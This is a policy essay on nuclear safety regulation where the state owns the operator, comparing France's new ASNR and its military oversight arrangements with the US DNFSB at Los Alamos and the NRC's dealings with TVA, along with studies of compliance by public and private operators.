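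Laernoes asked Abadie how he would guarantee that safety came before the need for electricity. He replied that the authority's only mandate was safety and radiation protection. He argued that France should keep spare generating capacity and prepare early for the ageing of its reactors, so that the government never has to choose between safety and supply, and cited the corrosion crisis as proof of the danger. The advice is sensible, but EDF and the government decide how much spare capacity France has. Abadie did not say what he would do if they had failed to provide it.

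At OPECST in January 2025, Piednoir, who supported the reform, said that safety had to remain affordable for the organisations concerned. Abadie answered that economic cost was not part of ASNR's mandate, although ASNR would have to deal with economic constraints. He added that because France gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power, closing a plant does not raise the same question there as in the United States.

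### A new authority without a budget

In autumn 2024, before ASNR existed, the heads of ASN and IRSN wrote jointly to the finance ministry, whose first figures were €37 million below what they thought ASNR needed for its running costs. Doroszczuk, ASN's chairman, said the authority could not function on that amount. The government then found about €20 million more. The finance ministry also manages the state's holding in EDF, which makes the episode look bad, but it was holding down spending at every public body that year, and that probably explains the shortfall.

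France then began 2025 without a state budget. Public bodies worked under temporary rules that carried over existing spending, which suited ASNR badly because it was new. The rules did not cover €15.7 million of pay rises or a further adjustment of about €20 million, and they did not renew taxes that had gone to IRSN. Abadie told OPECST that ASNR could pay its staff and manage the shortfall but might soon be under strain. The budget law of 14 February ended the uncertainty.

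The reform also changed how nuclear safety oversight is funded. Until 2024, nuclear operators paid IRSN a levy of about €60 million a year, an arrangement Lacoste had welcomed in 2011. According to ASNR's *Les acteurs du contrôle de la sûreté nucléaire et de la radioprotection* (2026), the state replaced the levy with ordinary budget funding. Nearly all of ASNR's money now comes from a single budget line, which parliament can easily follow or cut.

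The 2025 budget gave ASNR €359 million. The draft 2026 budget, as it stood in December 2025, reduced this to €350.3 million. It cut non-staff spending by about 10%, from €135.3 million to €121.5 million, while staff costs rose slightly. The draft kept the limit on staff numbers at 2,025 full-time posts, although the government had reorganised the regulator to cope with a nuclear revival.

### Decisions since January 2025

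ASNR continued to function in 2025, despite fears that the reorganisation would cause a breakdown. Its commissioners met 48 times that year, took 29 decisions and gave 19 opinions. At the end of the year, the authority employed 2,126 people, including 367 inspectors.

ASNR's most important decision on existing reactors came in July 2025, when it set the conditions on which EDF may run its twenty 1,300-megawatt reactors until they are 50 years old. ASNR (2026) notes that this was well before the first reactor, at Paluel, began its ten-yearly inspection in January 2026. EDF therefore knew what it had to do before the work started. By then EDF had also found more than 80 significant stress corrosion cracks, some of which cast doubt on the strength of the pipes. ASNR considered the problem under control because EDF knew which pipes were vulnerable and could inspect and replace them.

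ASNR was also preparing an opinion, due at the end of 2026, on whether the reactors could run beyond 60 years. According to ASNR's slides in Département de la Moselle's *Poursuite de fonctionnement des CNPE au-delà de 50 ans* (2026), reviews every ten years come too late to inform energy policy, so it asked EDF to make its case early. This is a practical response to the dilemma of 2022, because if an irreplaceable part is going to wear out, the government needs to know while there is still time to build other generating capacity.

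In early 2026, ASNR finished its technical review of the two new reactors planned at Penly and found nothing that would block them. It expected to give its formal position later in the year. At Gravelines, where the ground is soft to a great depth, ASNR raised concerns about the foundations, and EDF had to supply more evidence.

The merger contributed little to the speed of these reviews. ASN and IRSN had started the work on the 1,300-megawatt reactors before they merged, and the Penly review built on their 2019 examination of the design. By March 2026 ASNR had still not combined the departments that assess files with those that prepare decisions, which was meant to be the main source of the merger's promised efficiency.

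After the trouble with the Flamanville vessel, ASNR changed its oversight of heavy components to check design and manufacture earlier and find defects before parts were installed. It reviewed the design of large components for the first EPR 2 reactors, which allowed manufacturers to start making those parts. Checking earlier removes much of the incentive to install first and test later. It also meant that companies were spending money on the reactors before the government had authorised their creation, and each finished component makes a refusal more expensive.

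ASNR has continued to criticise EDF in public. It found weaknesses in how EDF prepared maintenance, managed spare parts and supervised subcontractors. In its assessment of the plants, ASNR (2026) also reported renewed errors in configuring circuits, and four fires outside the nuclear areas that triggered emergency plans but did not affect safety.

ASNR's sharpest criticism of a public body was that the CEA's programme for dismantling old installations, which the civil and military safety authorities had approved in 2019, was far behind and needed a thorough revision. ASNR called for protected funding and staff. The 2025 budget law assigned the CEA up to €240 million from the tax on nuclear installations to help pay for a new research reactor, the Jules Horowitz. The state had found money for this reactor before securing enough to dismantle the old installations. ASNR could ask for a new timetable,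 but it could not make the state pay for the work.

Two of the safeguards in the 2024 law were delayed. The ethics committee first met on 11 December 2025, almost a year after the merger, and ASNR planned to set up the scientific council only in 2026. The ethics committee advises on staff who leave for the industry or come from it, which is delicate because such moves are one of the oldest routes to regulatory capture. In his account of the year, the director general, Olivier Gupta, called it "essential to encourage mobility between ASNR and the organisations it oversees" (ASNR's English text). He had in mind the small pool of specialists and the spread of a safety culture.

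### What a majority can change

The government did not use the reform to take back any powers it had given up in 2006, and one protection for commissioners has become stronger. Removing a commissioner for a serious breach of duty now requires the other members to establish the breach, whereas the 2006 law let the President act without their agreement.

Still, a government that owned EDF abolished the institute that checked EDF's calculations, and it needed only an ordinary law to do so. Its main difficulty was winning a majority in parliament. It failed to do so in 2023 and succeeded in 2024 only after accepting a clause on parliamentary scrutiny that it had resisted. Appointing a chairman is easier, because the parliamentary committees can block the President's choice only if three-fifths of the votes cast are against it.

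International and European law limit how far a parliamentary majority can weaken the regulator. The Convention on Nuclear Safety and a European directive of 2009 require France to keep its regulator effectively separate from any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. The convention also requires that the regulator have adequate powers and resources. A law that put ASNR back under the energy ministry would be hard to reconcile with these rules. But the rules do not require a separate institute of experts, and they still allow a government to reduce the regulator's powers or budget considerably.

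Most of the supervision therefore falls to parliament. OPECST notes that the faulty welds at Flamanville and the stress corrosion first came up at its annual hearings with ASN, and it later examined both in detail. It questioned Abadie again in May 2025 (*Audition M. Pierre-Marie Abadie*, 2025). The reform also required ASNR to give OPECST a second report on the merger by 1 July 2026, and foreign regulators are due to review the authority in 2027. Those regulators will be able to examine whether ASNR's experts still disagree with its decisions in writing, which the deputies could only guess at when they voted.

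## Military nuclear sites and their separate overseers

ASNR regulates only civil nuclear activities. France also builds nuclear warheads and submarine reactors, and a different official, the defence delegate (DSND, the French initials), oversees the safety of that work. The operators include the navy and the CEA's military division. The state's conflict of interest as owner is at least as strong here as at EDF, because the state is also the only customer.

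The United States has a similar division. An independent commission licenses commercial reactors, while the Department of Energy owns the nuclear weapons plants and enforces its own safety rules there. Since 1988 a small federal board has publicly advised the department, but it cannot stop the department's work.

### The French defence delegate

Lacoste began his February 2011 hearing by pointing out that ASN and the defence delegate were distinct. He said they coordinated closely and exchanged staff and ideas (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 41*, 2011). But their legal positions are very different.

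The delegate answers to the defence minister and the minister for industry, whose departments run or supervise the sites. A decree of July 2001 sets a renewable five-year term. In May 2011 President Sarkozy appointed a new delegate, although the previous one had more than two years left. The deputy Danielle Bousquet (2012) asked the defence minister why in *Question écrite n° 127808*. Her question lapsed when parliament's term ended, and Michel Lesage put it to the next government in *Question écrite n° 4116*.

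The ministry replied in October 2012 that the delegate holds one of the senior posts to which the government may appoint and remove people at will, whatever the official length of the term. It did not say why the delegate had left. He may have been due for another job, and nothing in the exchange suggests a quarrel over safety. But ministers could lawfully have removed him over such a quarrel, whereas the President could dismiss an ASN commissioner only for a serious breach of duty.

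The delegate also depends on ministers for expertise. The economy and defence ministers set the rules for his technical commissions in the Bulletin officiel des armées' *Arrêté relatif aux commissions techniques de sûreté nucléaire placées auprès du délégué* (2007). Until 2025 he could also draw on IRSN, which had a deputy director general for defence work. The reform that created ASNR moved IRSN's defence experts into a new directorate of the armed forces ministry, according to the Journal officiel's *Arrêté du 27/02/25 portant diverses dispositions consécutives à la loi n° 2024-450* (2025). They now work for a ministry that operates nuclear reactors, although the same law freed IRSN's civil experts from supervision by five ministries.

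### Who decides that a site is military

SFRP (2024), the French radiation protection society, lists five legal regimes for nuclear activity in France, including one for ordinary nuclear installations and one for those that concern defence. For large sites, the Prime Minister decides which of these two regimes applies, on a proposal from the defence or industry minister, and draws the site's boundary. ASNR has no veto over the decision. The Prime Minister can later declassify a site, which brings it under the civil authority.

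The boundary matters because, under the *Loi TSN* (2006), any equipment inside it that a defence installation needs in order to operate counts as part of that installation. A boiler house or a waste store can therefore fall under the defence delegate even if it contains nothing secret. Marcoule and Pierrelatte, which is next to the Tricastin reactors, have had civil and secret installations side by side, with different overseers.

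Oversight of smaller items depends more on their purpose than on who owns them. An instruction in the Bulletin officiel des armées assigns the armed forces' radiation sources to different safety authorities according to each source's purpose.

This is a sensible way to protect military secrets, but it lets the government classify sites it owns. A minister who wanted to avoid ASNR would still have to show some connection with defence, and France has not moved EDF's power reactors into the secret regime. The risk is greater at sites that do both civil and military work, where the government has more choice over which regime applies.

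ASNR's independence is also limited at civil sites, where the ecology minister is responsible for protecting nuclear material against theft and sabotage. According to ASNR, a senior defence and security official in that ministry drafts the security rules, grants the authorisations and carries out the inspections, with support from the armed forces minister. ASNR meets regularly with this security authority but does not decide whether a plant's guards and fences are good enough.

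### What the public learns

The 2006 law exempts defence sites from much of the ordinary environmental code. Some duty to inform the public remains, and the law leaves it to a decree to reconcile this duty with military needs. The *Directive interministérielle du 7 avril 2005 sur l'action des pouvoirs publics* (2005) covers the health and environmental effects of secret installations and of the ports where nuclear-powered warships are based. It allows for defence secrecy as long as this does not hamper the response to an emergency.

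That duty concerns what leaves the site, such as a discharge into a river. Findings about conditions inside go to the delegate. A 2007 order in the Bulletin officiel des armées requires operators of secret sites to give him access to their documents and to report modifications and incidents. He therefore receives a good deal of information, but outsiders cannot compare his findings with what the ministers did about them, as they can with ASN's published inspection letters.

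### The end of the Atomic Energy Commission

In 1976 France put its civil safety experts in an institute inside the CEA. According to Energethique, an account by retired CEA staff, the prevailing argument was that the best experts already worked there. Energethique contrasts this with the American decision to split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC).

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run the US nuclear programme, including weapons. A 1954 law opened nuclear power to private companies and required the AEC both to encourage the new industry and to license its reactors. Critics argued that one agency could not do both jobs properly. Their case grew stronger in 1972 and 1973, when some of the AEC's own specialists testified at its long public hearings that they doubted emergency cooling systems would work as claimed.

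The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC. It gave licensing to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research, promotion and weapons to an agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. Safety was one reason for the change, but after the 1973 oil embargo Congress also wanted an agency to develop new sources of energy.

The split of the AEC left ownership and safety regulation of the weapons plants together, and the Department of Energy held both roles. This was partly because the AEC had never licensed the plants, so there was no licensing process to hand over. The public arguments of the early 1970s had also been about power stations, and public hearings, at which opponents could question the operator's engineers, were hard to combine with secret work.

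Private contractors run most of the sites. The Department of Energy writes safety requirements into their contracts, approves each site's safety analysis and sends its own inspectors. It can cut a contractor's fee and, since 1988, can fine many contractors. But the department also sets the production targets and asks Congress for the money. The official responsible for safety and the official who must wait for plutonium when a plant closes for repairs both work for the Secretary of Energy.

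Secrecy made the results difficult to judge. In 1986 the department released about 19,000 pages of records on Hanford, its plutonium site in Washington state. They showed that the site had released large amounts of radioactive iodine in the 1940s, some forty years before nearby residents found out. The Chernobyl accident that April drew attention to the department's ageing reactors, and by 1988 the main ones had stopped operating.

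### A board that can only recommend

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in September 1988. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026), a slide presentation by a Department of Energy official, attributes the decision to growing concern about how well the department protected workers and the public. The slides quote the law's description of the Secretary of Energy as "operator and regulator" of the sites. Congress left both roles with the Secretary and added the board as an outside adviser.

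The board has five members, who must be respected experts in nuclear safety. According to the DNFSB, the President nominates them from civilian life, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The board has its own budget and technical staff, including engineers stationed at the main sites. It does not oversee naval reactors or the design of weapons.

The law gives the board ready access to the department's sites, staff and information, subject to security clearance and a need to know. It can also hold hearings, issue subpoenas and require the department to report on a problem by a set date. Its main power is the formal recommendation, which works as follows:

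1. The board sends the Secretary a draft, a step that Congress added in 2013, and considers the department's comments.
2. It then publishes the recommendation, unless the contents are classified.
3. The Secretary has 45 days to accept or reject it, in whole or in part, and can ask for more time.
4. If the Secretary rejects it, the board can reaffirm it. The Secretary then makes a final decision and explains it to Congress.
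5. If the Secretary accepts it, the department has to produce a plan, normally carry it out within a year, and tell Congress if the work will take longer.

If the board finds a severe or imminent danger, it sends its recommendation to the President, who decides. The board cannot close a building itself, even in an emergency, whereas ASN could act alone in such a case.

U.S. energy secretaries have accepted, at least in part, nearly all the recommendations of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. But in 2019 Rick Perry rejected one about the tritium plants at Savannah River in South Carolina, saying the department was already dealing with the problem.

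### The plutonium building at Los Alamos

In October 2009 the board issued a recommendation on PF-4, the building at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico where the laboratory makes plutonium into parts for warheads. Like ASN's case at Tricastin, it concerned an earthquake. The building's safety analysis, which the department had approved in December 2008, covered an earthquake that started a fire. Even allowing for the building's protections, the analysis estimated that someone at the site boundary would receive a dose more than a hundred times the department's guideline of 25 rem.

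The department's own contractor had calculated the dose, and the department had approved the analysis and let the building keep operating. The board objected to the decision and published the figure. It recommended that the department reduce the danger at once, for instance by moving plutonium into stronger containers, and find a lasting solution.

Secretary Steven Chu accepted the recommendation in February 2010, and the department produced its plan that July. The laboratory allowed less plutonium on the main floor, removed material that could burn, and strengthened parts of the structure. These measures substantially reduced the calculated dose. The board then challenged the new calculations as too optimistic, and further studies raised doubts about whether the building would stay standing.

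The department had also planned to upgrade the ventilation so that it would keep filtering the air after a severe earthquake. By 2022 it had dropped the plan to bring that system up to its highest safety standard. Shetty (2025), in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*, writes that the board sent the department another report on PF-4 in October 2025, sixteen years after the recommendation.

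At Tricastin, by contrast, EDF finished the repair in about ten weeks. The comparison makes ASN look somewhat better than it should, because an embankment is easier to strengthen than a building full of plutonium, and the United States had no other building that could do the same work. But ASN had made the repair a condition of restarting the plant. The Los Alamos building kept operating while the department and the board argued over the calculations, so delay did the department much less harm than it did EDF.

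The recommendation still did some good, because less plutonium on the main floor means a smaller release in an earthquake, whatever happens to the ventilation. The department might have taken these steps without the board, but probably later, since it had approved the safety analysis ten months before the board intervened.

### Order 140.1

In May 2018 the department issued Order 140.1, which replaced its 2001 instructions for dealing with the board. Officials said it would clarify responsibilities and make communication with the board consistent. The order required contractors to go through the department before answering many of the board's requests, and it let officials withhold documents still part of an internal discussion. It also defined the board's work as addressing risks to people outside the sites, which excluded many lower-hazard buildings and most questions about the safety of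 the department's own workers.

The department had some reason to want changes. A contractor who gets informal requests from the board's staff may treat them as instructions, although only the department has authority over the contract. Engineers may also write less candidly in a draft if they know an outside body will read it. These concerns could justify a rule about who signs a letter, but they don't justify keeping the board out of a building on the grounds that its hazards threaten only the people inside.

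The board held public hearings starting in August 2018 and told the department that the order conflicted with the law. American courts tend to stay out of such disputes, as Wilson and Rachal had noted, so the board could not easily enforce its view and had to rely on Congress.

Congress responded in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020, which became law in December 2019. The act gave the board "prompt and unfettered access" to defence nuclear facilities, whatever hazard category the department assigned them, and confirmed that workers' safety was part of the board's job. The department issued a revised order in June 2020, and in 2022 the two bodies signed an agreement on how to work together.

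Congress took nineteen months to overrule the order, and during that time the department could decide how to interpret limits it had written itself. The board won because several of the sites are in the states of influential senators, and because its hearings gave those senators material they could use. An adviser whose objections were classified would have found it harder to get the senators' help.

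### A board without members

The same act contained a provision that later weakened the board. According to *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), by Congress's audit office, GAO, the provision barred members in most cases from staying on after their terms ended. Members could previously remain until a successor arrived, which protected the board from slow nominations. Now a President can empty the board by nominating no one as terms expire.

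The board needs three members for a quorum and lost it in January 2025, when only Thomas Summers and Patricia Lee remained. Summers' term ended on 18 October 2025, leaving Lee as the only member. The Spokesman-Review, a Washington state newspaper, reported that month that the board would lose its power to make formal recommendations after a full year without a quorum. It needed two new members by January 2026 to keep that power.

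The staff could keep working without a quorum. The trade publication Exchange Monitor reported that, before he left, Summers delegated some powers to senior officials, including the power to require reports from the department. The board's inspector general put organisational health first among the board's challenges for the 2026 fiscal year (DNFSB OIG, *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges*, 2025).

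Losing the formal recommendation matters, even though the Secretary could always reject one, because the Secretary must answer a recommendation publicly and by a deadline. A letter from the staff may contain the same engineering analysis, but the Secretary can ignore it.

There is little evidence that anyone left the seats vacant to punish the board. Nominations to small agencies are often slow under presidents of both parties. But the board has had opponents in government. In 2017 its own chairman, Sean Sullivan, privately proposed to the White House that the board be abolished.

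### What access and publicity can achieve

An adviser like the board is most useful while a facility is still being designed. Changing a drawing costs little, and the department knows that a public objection may lead Congress to question the project's funding. Once a plant is operating, the department weighs the same objection against a production schedule, as it did at Los Alamos. The adviser then depends on the Secretary being willing to pay for repairs and on someone in Congress continuing to ask about them.

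Secrecy does the most harm at that second stage. The board's engineers have clearances, so they can normally find faults despite classification, but they are limited in whom they can tell. A classified recommendation still reaches the Secretary and a few committees of Congress, but local officials, journalists and independent engineers cannot use it to put pressure on the department. The French delegate works under similar limits, and the ministers he might embarrass can replace him.

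This is a reason to give overseers more power where there is more secrecy, but both countries have given them less. ASN and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which work largely in public, can stop a reactor, while the board can apply pressure only through publicity, at sites where much of the evidence is secret.

### The case for internal oversight

Governments have legitimate reasons for this arrangement. Giving outsiders clearances increases the number of people who might leak a weapon design. An internal inspector already has clearance and can see the whole process, while an outside body may spend months negotiating over documents. An internal official can also stop work at once, without a hearing or formal notice.

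The strongest argument concerns expertise, because few people understand how to handle plutonium in bulk and most of them learned it inside the weapons programme. Lee, the board's last remaining member, spent two decades in leadership roles at Savannah River National Laboratory, according to ANS's *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum*. An outside overseer will usually have to recruit from the organisations it oversees, so it won't be fully separate from them.

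The best American example of self-regulation is the programme that builds and oversees the navy's reactors. The navy says the programme has never had a reactor accident. Its director serves for eight years, longer than most ministers or secretaries, which makes it easier to refuse requests from the fleet. The programme also controls design, training and maintenance, so it can correct a fault without persuading another agency. However, outsiders cannot verify much of this record, and the programme's small, uniform set of reactors is easier to manage than a collection of ageing plutonium plants.

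Los Alamos also shows that internal oversight can be effective. In June 2013 the laboratory's director halted most work in PF-4 because of weaknesses in the procedures that prevent an accidental chain reaction, and some of that work did not resume for more than three years. No outside body could have ordered the stop so quickly, but reviewers from the department and the board had been reporting problems with those procedures long before the director acted.

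## Public operators under outside regulators in the United States

The US government also owns power reactors through the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that Congress created in 1933 and that sells electricity in seven states. Unlike the plutonium building at Los Alamos, these reactors have an outside regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), that can shut them down. The NRC took over reactor licensing after Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, and it applies the same rules to TVA as to private companies.

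TVA is the closest American equivalent to EDF, though it is less of a state-owned champion because it does not build reactors for export. According to Koppell, TVA funds itself from retained earnings and bonds. Its customers therefore pay when a reactor is idle, and the federal government has less to lose from a shutdown than the French state does.

### The shutdown of 1985

Between 1981 and 1984 the NRC fined TVA an average of just over $100,000 a year for breaking safety rules at Browns Ferry, its three-reactor plant in Alabama. One of these 1,100-megawatt reactors would earn that much in about three hours, assuming a power price of $30 per megawatt-hour. In July 1984 the NRC went further and ordered TVA to carry out an improvement programme and report on its progress.

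Unit 2 stopped for refuelling that September. Unit 3 had serious incidents in October and the following February. On 19 March 1985 TVA announced that it would keep all three reactors shut until it had corrected the weaknesses in how it ran the plant. Around the same time it shut both reactors at Sequoyah in Tennessee, which left it with no working reactors.

The NRC had not ordered this. World Nuclear News' *TVA uprate returning reactor and consider more* calls it a commercial decision, while the trade magazine NS Energy says TVA had lost confidence in its own abilities. Lochbaum (2011), in *Fission Stories #44*, puts "voluntarily" in quotation marks and calls TVA's safety record at the time abysmal. He was writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which often criticises the industry. His scepticism seems fair, because TVA was already under an NRC order and could expect more orders if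 it carried on. EDF was in a similar position when it found cracked pipes in 2021.

Once the reactors were off, the NRC had much more influence. In September 1985 it formally asked TVA to explain how it would correct its management before restarting any reactor. TVA replied with a Nuclear Performance Plan, which covered the whole corporation and then each plant. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on Tennessee Valley Authority* (1988) covered the problems TVA had to resolve before starting either Sequoyah reactor. In its *Safety Evaluation Report on Tennessee Valley Authority* (1989), the NRC assessed the plan for Browns Ferry unit 2 and said that inspectors would also check whether TVA was carrying it out. NRC staff published the last supplement to that report (1991) nearly two years later, and unit 2 restarted the same year.

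| Reactor | Stopped | Restarted | Time out of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoyah 1 and 2 | 1985 | 1988 | about 3 years |
| Browns Ferry 2 | September 1984 | 1991 | more than 6 years |
| Browns Ferry 3 | March 1985 | 1995 | about 10 years |
| Browns Ferry 1 | March 1985 | 2007 | 22 years |

The NRC did not cause all of this delay. TVA repaired the Browns Ferry reactors one after another and did not decide to restart unit 1 until 2002. It had stopped building three other reactors in the mid-1980s, including one that was 88% complete. World Nuclear News reports that the idle and unfinished plants left TVA with heavy debts.

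No French shutdown has lasted nearly as long. But TVA had coal plants and dams to fall back on, whereas France relies mostly on its reactors. And because TVA closed its reactors itself, the NRC never had to decide whether to order a federal corporation to shut them down. Two years later, the NRC did order a private company, Philadelphia Electric, to shut down its Peach Bottom plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty.

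Browns Ferry had safety problems again after its long closure. Once unit 1 restarted, the NRC found a faulty valve that might have been out of order for many months. It gave the plant a "red" finding, its most serious grade, which only four other plants had ever received, according to ENR's *NRC Will Rule by Month's End on TVA Nuclear Plant's Safety Status*. A team of 23 inspectors then examined the plant's management more widely, and the NRC had doubts about whether the plant's workers were willing to report problems.

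### Retaliation against staff

Inspectors see only a little of what happens in a plant, so the NRC depends on employees to report safety concerns and forbids operators from punishing them for it. It uses the term "chilled work environment" for a workplace where people keep quiet for fear of reprisal.

TVA has had this problem repeatedly. The NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Reactor Licensees* lists a proposed $88,000 penalty in 2001 for discrimination against a maintenance specialist at Watts Bar, TVA's third nuclear plant. In 2009 the NRC issued an order about how TVA handled disciplinary action against employees. Some years later the NRC sent Watts Bar a letter about a chilled work environment, and inspectors following up on it found that TVA had not carried out the 2009 order. In July 2017 the NRC issued another order requiring TVA to confirm that it was properly implementing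 all the earlier ones.

In the largest retaliation case, in August 2020, the NRC staff proposed to fine TVA $606,942 for four violations and banned a former vice president from NRC-licensed work for five years. According to the NRC's announcement, two TVA employees had suffered adverse treatment after raising concerns about a chilled work environment. TVA told Utility Dive that it had investigated the same events and reached a different conclusion. The NRC imposed the fine that October, and TVA challenged it.

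After the commissioners ruled in a related proceeding, the staff withdrew their findings of deliberate misconduct on three of the four violations, along with the related actions against the two managers (the NRC's *Rescission of Escalated Enforcement Action*), but they kept the fine. On 3 November 2021 a panel of the NRC's own administrative judges ruled in TVA's favor on three violations and part of the fourth. Five days later the staff withdrew everything that remained.

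The judges objected to the staff's legal test, under which an employer retaliates if it does anything that might dissuade a reasonable worker from raising a concern. Under that test, a manager's complaint about a colleague could count as retaliation, and so could the company's investigation of the complaint. The judges held that the law covers only actions that change an employee's pay or conditions of work, and that a reasonable period of paid leave during an investigation does not count. *NRC Rescinds Entire Enforcement Action Against TVA* (2021), by TVA's law firm, Pillsbury, sets out this reasoning.

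None of these arguments depended on who owns TVA, and Pillsbury presented the ruling as a victory for the whole industry. So the case is weak evidence that the government protected its own corporation. The case may still have had a bad effect on employees, because they saw the NRC accuse managers of retaliation and then withdraw every penalty.

TVA had won a similar case in 1998, when a federal appeals court overturned a Labor Department finding that TVA had refused to hire a man because of his history of raising safety concerns. The NRC had based a proposed fine on that finding. But TVA lost another case, in which OSHA, the Labor Department's workplace safety agency, ordered it to reinstate a woman it had put on paid leave and then dismissed after she raised nuclear safety concerns (*U.S. Department of Labor Orders Tennessee Valley Authority to Pay Back Wages*, 2019).

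In a separate case, the water level in part of the cooling system at Watts Bar 1 rose out of control for a time during the reactor's start-up in November 2015. The NRC said that control-room staff had "allowed production to override safety". In November 2020 it proposed penalties of $903,471 for this and related violations, which included giving investigators inaccurate information. The following July it withdrew its finding that some of the violations were wilful and dropped the penalties for those violations. The plant's operator, a federal corporation that does not have to make a profit, had still put output first, much as Wilson and Rachal would have predicted.

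### Do public operators break more rules?

In a 1977 essay in the National Affairs archive, Wilson and Rachal suggested that even efficient and responsive agencies might have a problem when one has to change another's behaviour. They thought this might matter more than the red tape and inefficiency that critics of bureaucracy usually complain about. They ended by warning that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible", and thought that people who wanted more regulation might have to leave daily management in private hands.

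Their only evidence was examples. Nearly forty years later, Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared public and private facilities of the same kind. They used federal records on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals covered by the Clean Air Act between 2000 and 2011. They also studied 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned about 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities.

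Public and private facilities might differ for reasons unrelated to ownership. Public hospitals may serve poorer areas, for example, and large plants have more rules to break. The two authors therefore used regressions that controlled for the facility's type or size, its earlier violations, previous enforcement, and local income, poverty and unemployment. They also allowed for differences between states and years. To study enforcement, they looked only at facilities that had broken a rule and examined which ones regulators punished.

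| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Power plant or hospital breaks air rules | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Power plant or hospital is a high-priority violator | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Water utility's health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Water utility's monitoring violations | 29% more | Yes |
| Violating plant or hospital receives any sanction | 1% less likely | No |
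| Violating plant or hospital receives a financial penalty | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Violating water utility faces formal enforcement | 3% less likely | No |

The differences in violations are consistent but fairly small in absolute terms. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals broke the air rules in a given year, and public ownership added about one percentage point. A public water utility would commit one extra monitoring violation every five or six years and one extra health violation every fifty years.

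The evidence on punishment is weaker because only one of the three differences is statistically significant. Konisky and Teodoro argue that the lack of significance matters less because they had records for almost every regulated facility, not just a sample. But they also write that significance tests separate real correlations from random variation, which complete records do not remove. The study gives good evidence that regulators fine public plants and hospitals less often, but does not establish that regulators are more lenient toward them in general.

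The gap in compliance with the air rules was no longer significant when Konisky and Teodoro included every kind of facility with large emissions, but they thought this wider group was too varied for a fair comparison. An earlier study of water utilities, by Wallsten and Kosec, had concluded that ownership made little difference, though Konisky and Teodoro say its detailed results broadly agree with theirs.

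They attribute the gap to politics. A private company can often pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers. The manager of a public plant needs elected officials to approve higher charges or more spending, and those officials may prefer to ask for an exemption. TVA won such an exemption from Congress for the Tellico Dam, which threatened an endangered species, after losing in court. Regulators may also depend on a public agency for essential services or see its managers as fellow public servants.

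The data somewhat support that last explanation. Local governments owned 302 of the 346 public power plants, and the federal government owned 15. A town that pays a fine to a state or federal agency loses money, unlike the French state when it fines EDF. Regulators still fined public facilities less, which suggests that they held back out of sympathy or fear of political consequences, even where the owner would have lost money.

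The study's figures provide only limited evidence about EDF, because a municipal power plant is not a national leader in a strategic industry and its closure would not embarrass a president. The owner's conflict of interest might be much stronger at a state-owned national champion, but closer supervision might offset it, since a nuclear regulator watches each plant far more closely than the Environmental Protection Agency watches a waterworks.

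Konisky said that privatisation was not the only solution, and that governments could offer public agencies stronger incentives and more help to comply, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015). In *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, a study of water pollution, Earnhart and Jacobson suggest that some violations at publicly owned treatment works are beyond the managers' control. They add that motives other than money may make managers respond more strongly to a regulator. If so, publishing a bad inspection report could affect a public operator more than a fine would.

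### Reactors sold to competitive companies

Evidence about nuclear plants comes from a different change of ownership. For decades, regulated utilities owned all American power reactors. State regulators set their prices, and their returns depended little on how efficiently they ran their plants. Starting in the late 1990s, the utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to companies that competed in wholesale electricity markets. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to make more money.

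*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes at those that were not. This method, difference-in-differences, controls for lasting differences between the two groups and for trends that affected both. The safety measures included unplanned emergency shutdowns, fires, serious enforcement actions by the NRC and workers' radiation doses. Hausman found that safety improved after the sales, even though the reactors also produced more electricity.

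She attributes this to the new owners' incentives. *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (Hausman, 2014) explains that a company selling power in a competitive market loses revenue whenever its reactor is off, so its managers gain by avoiding incidents. This incentive depends on a safety problem being likely to stop the plant, either through equipment failure or because the regulator steps in. It may also weaken once the owner expects to close a plant anyway. Hausman (2014) notes that some ageing American plants may struggle to stay profitable in the long run.

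The improvement is disputed. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, published in Energy Economics in 2019, re-examined the research on emergency shutdowns and corrected what it described as errors in method and data. The estimated effect of the sales became much smaller and was no longer statistically significant when the analysis left out 2008 and 2009. This criticism covers only one of the safety measures. It weakens the claim that the sales made reactors safer but does not support the original fear that the sales would make them more dangerous.

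Hausman's result does not confirm Konisky and Teodoro's, although both seem to favour private companies, because the two studies made different comparisons. Hausman's abstract calls the sellers "public utilities", which in American usage means companies that serve the public at regulated prices. The sellers were mostly owned by private investors, so her study is about competition among private owners and, however accurate its estimates, provides no evidence about state ownership.

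The two findings are compatible because managers in both studies respond to the incentives they face. Public managers may break more rules because they need political approval to pay for compliance, and competitive companies may run safer reactors because shutdowns cost them money. Neither result shows that a private reactor is safer than a state-owned one. Testing that would require many reactors to move between state and private ownership under the same regulator, and very few have.

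Hausman's argument about incentives implies that EDF has a reason to prevent faults, because it loses revenue when a reactor stops. But that loss also gives the government, as EDF's owner, a reason to pressure the regulator.

### Pressure on the NRC since 2025

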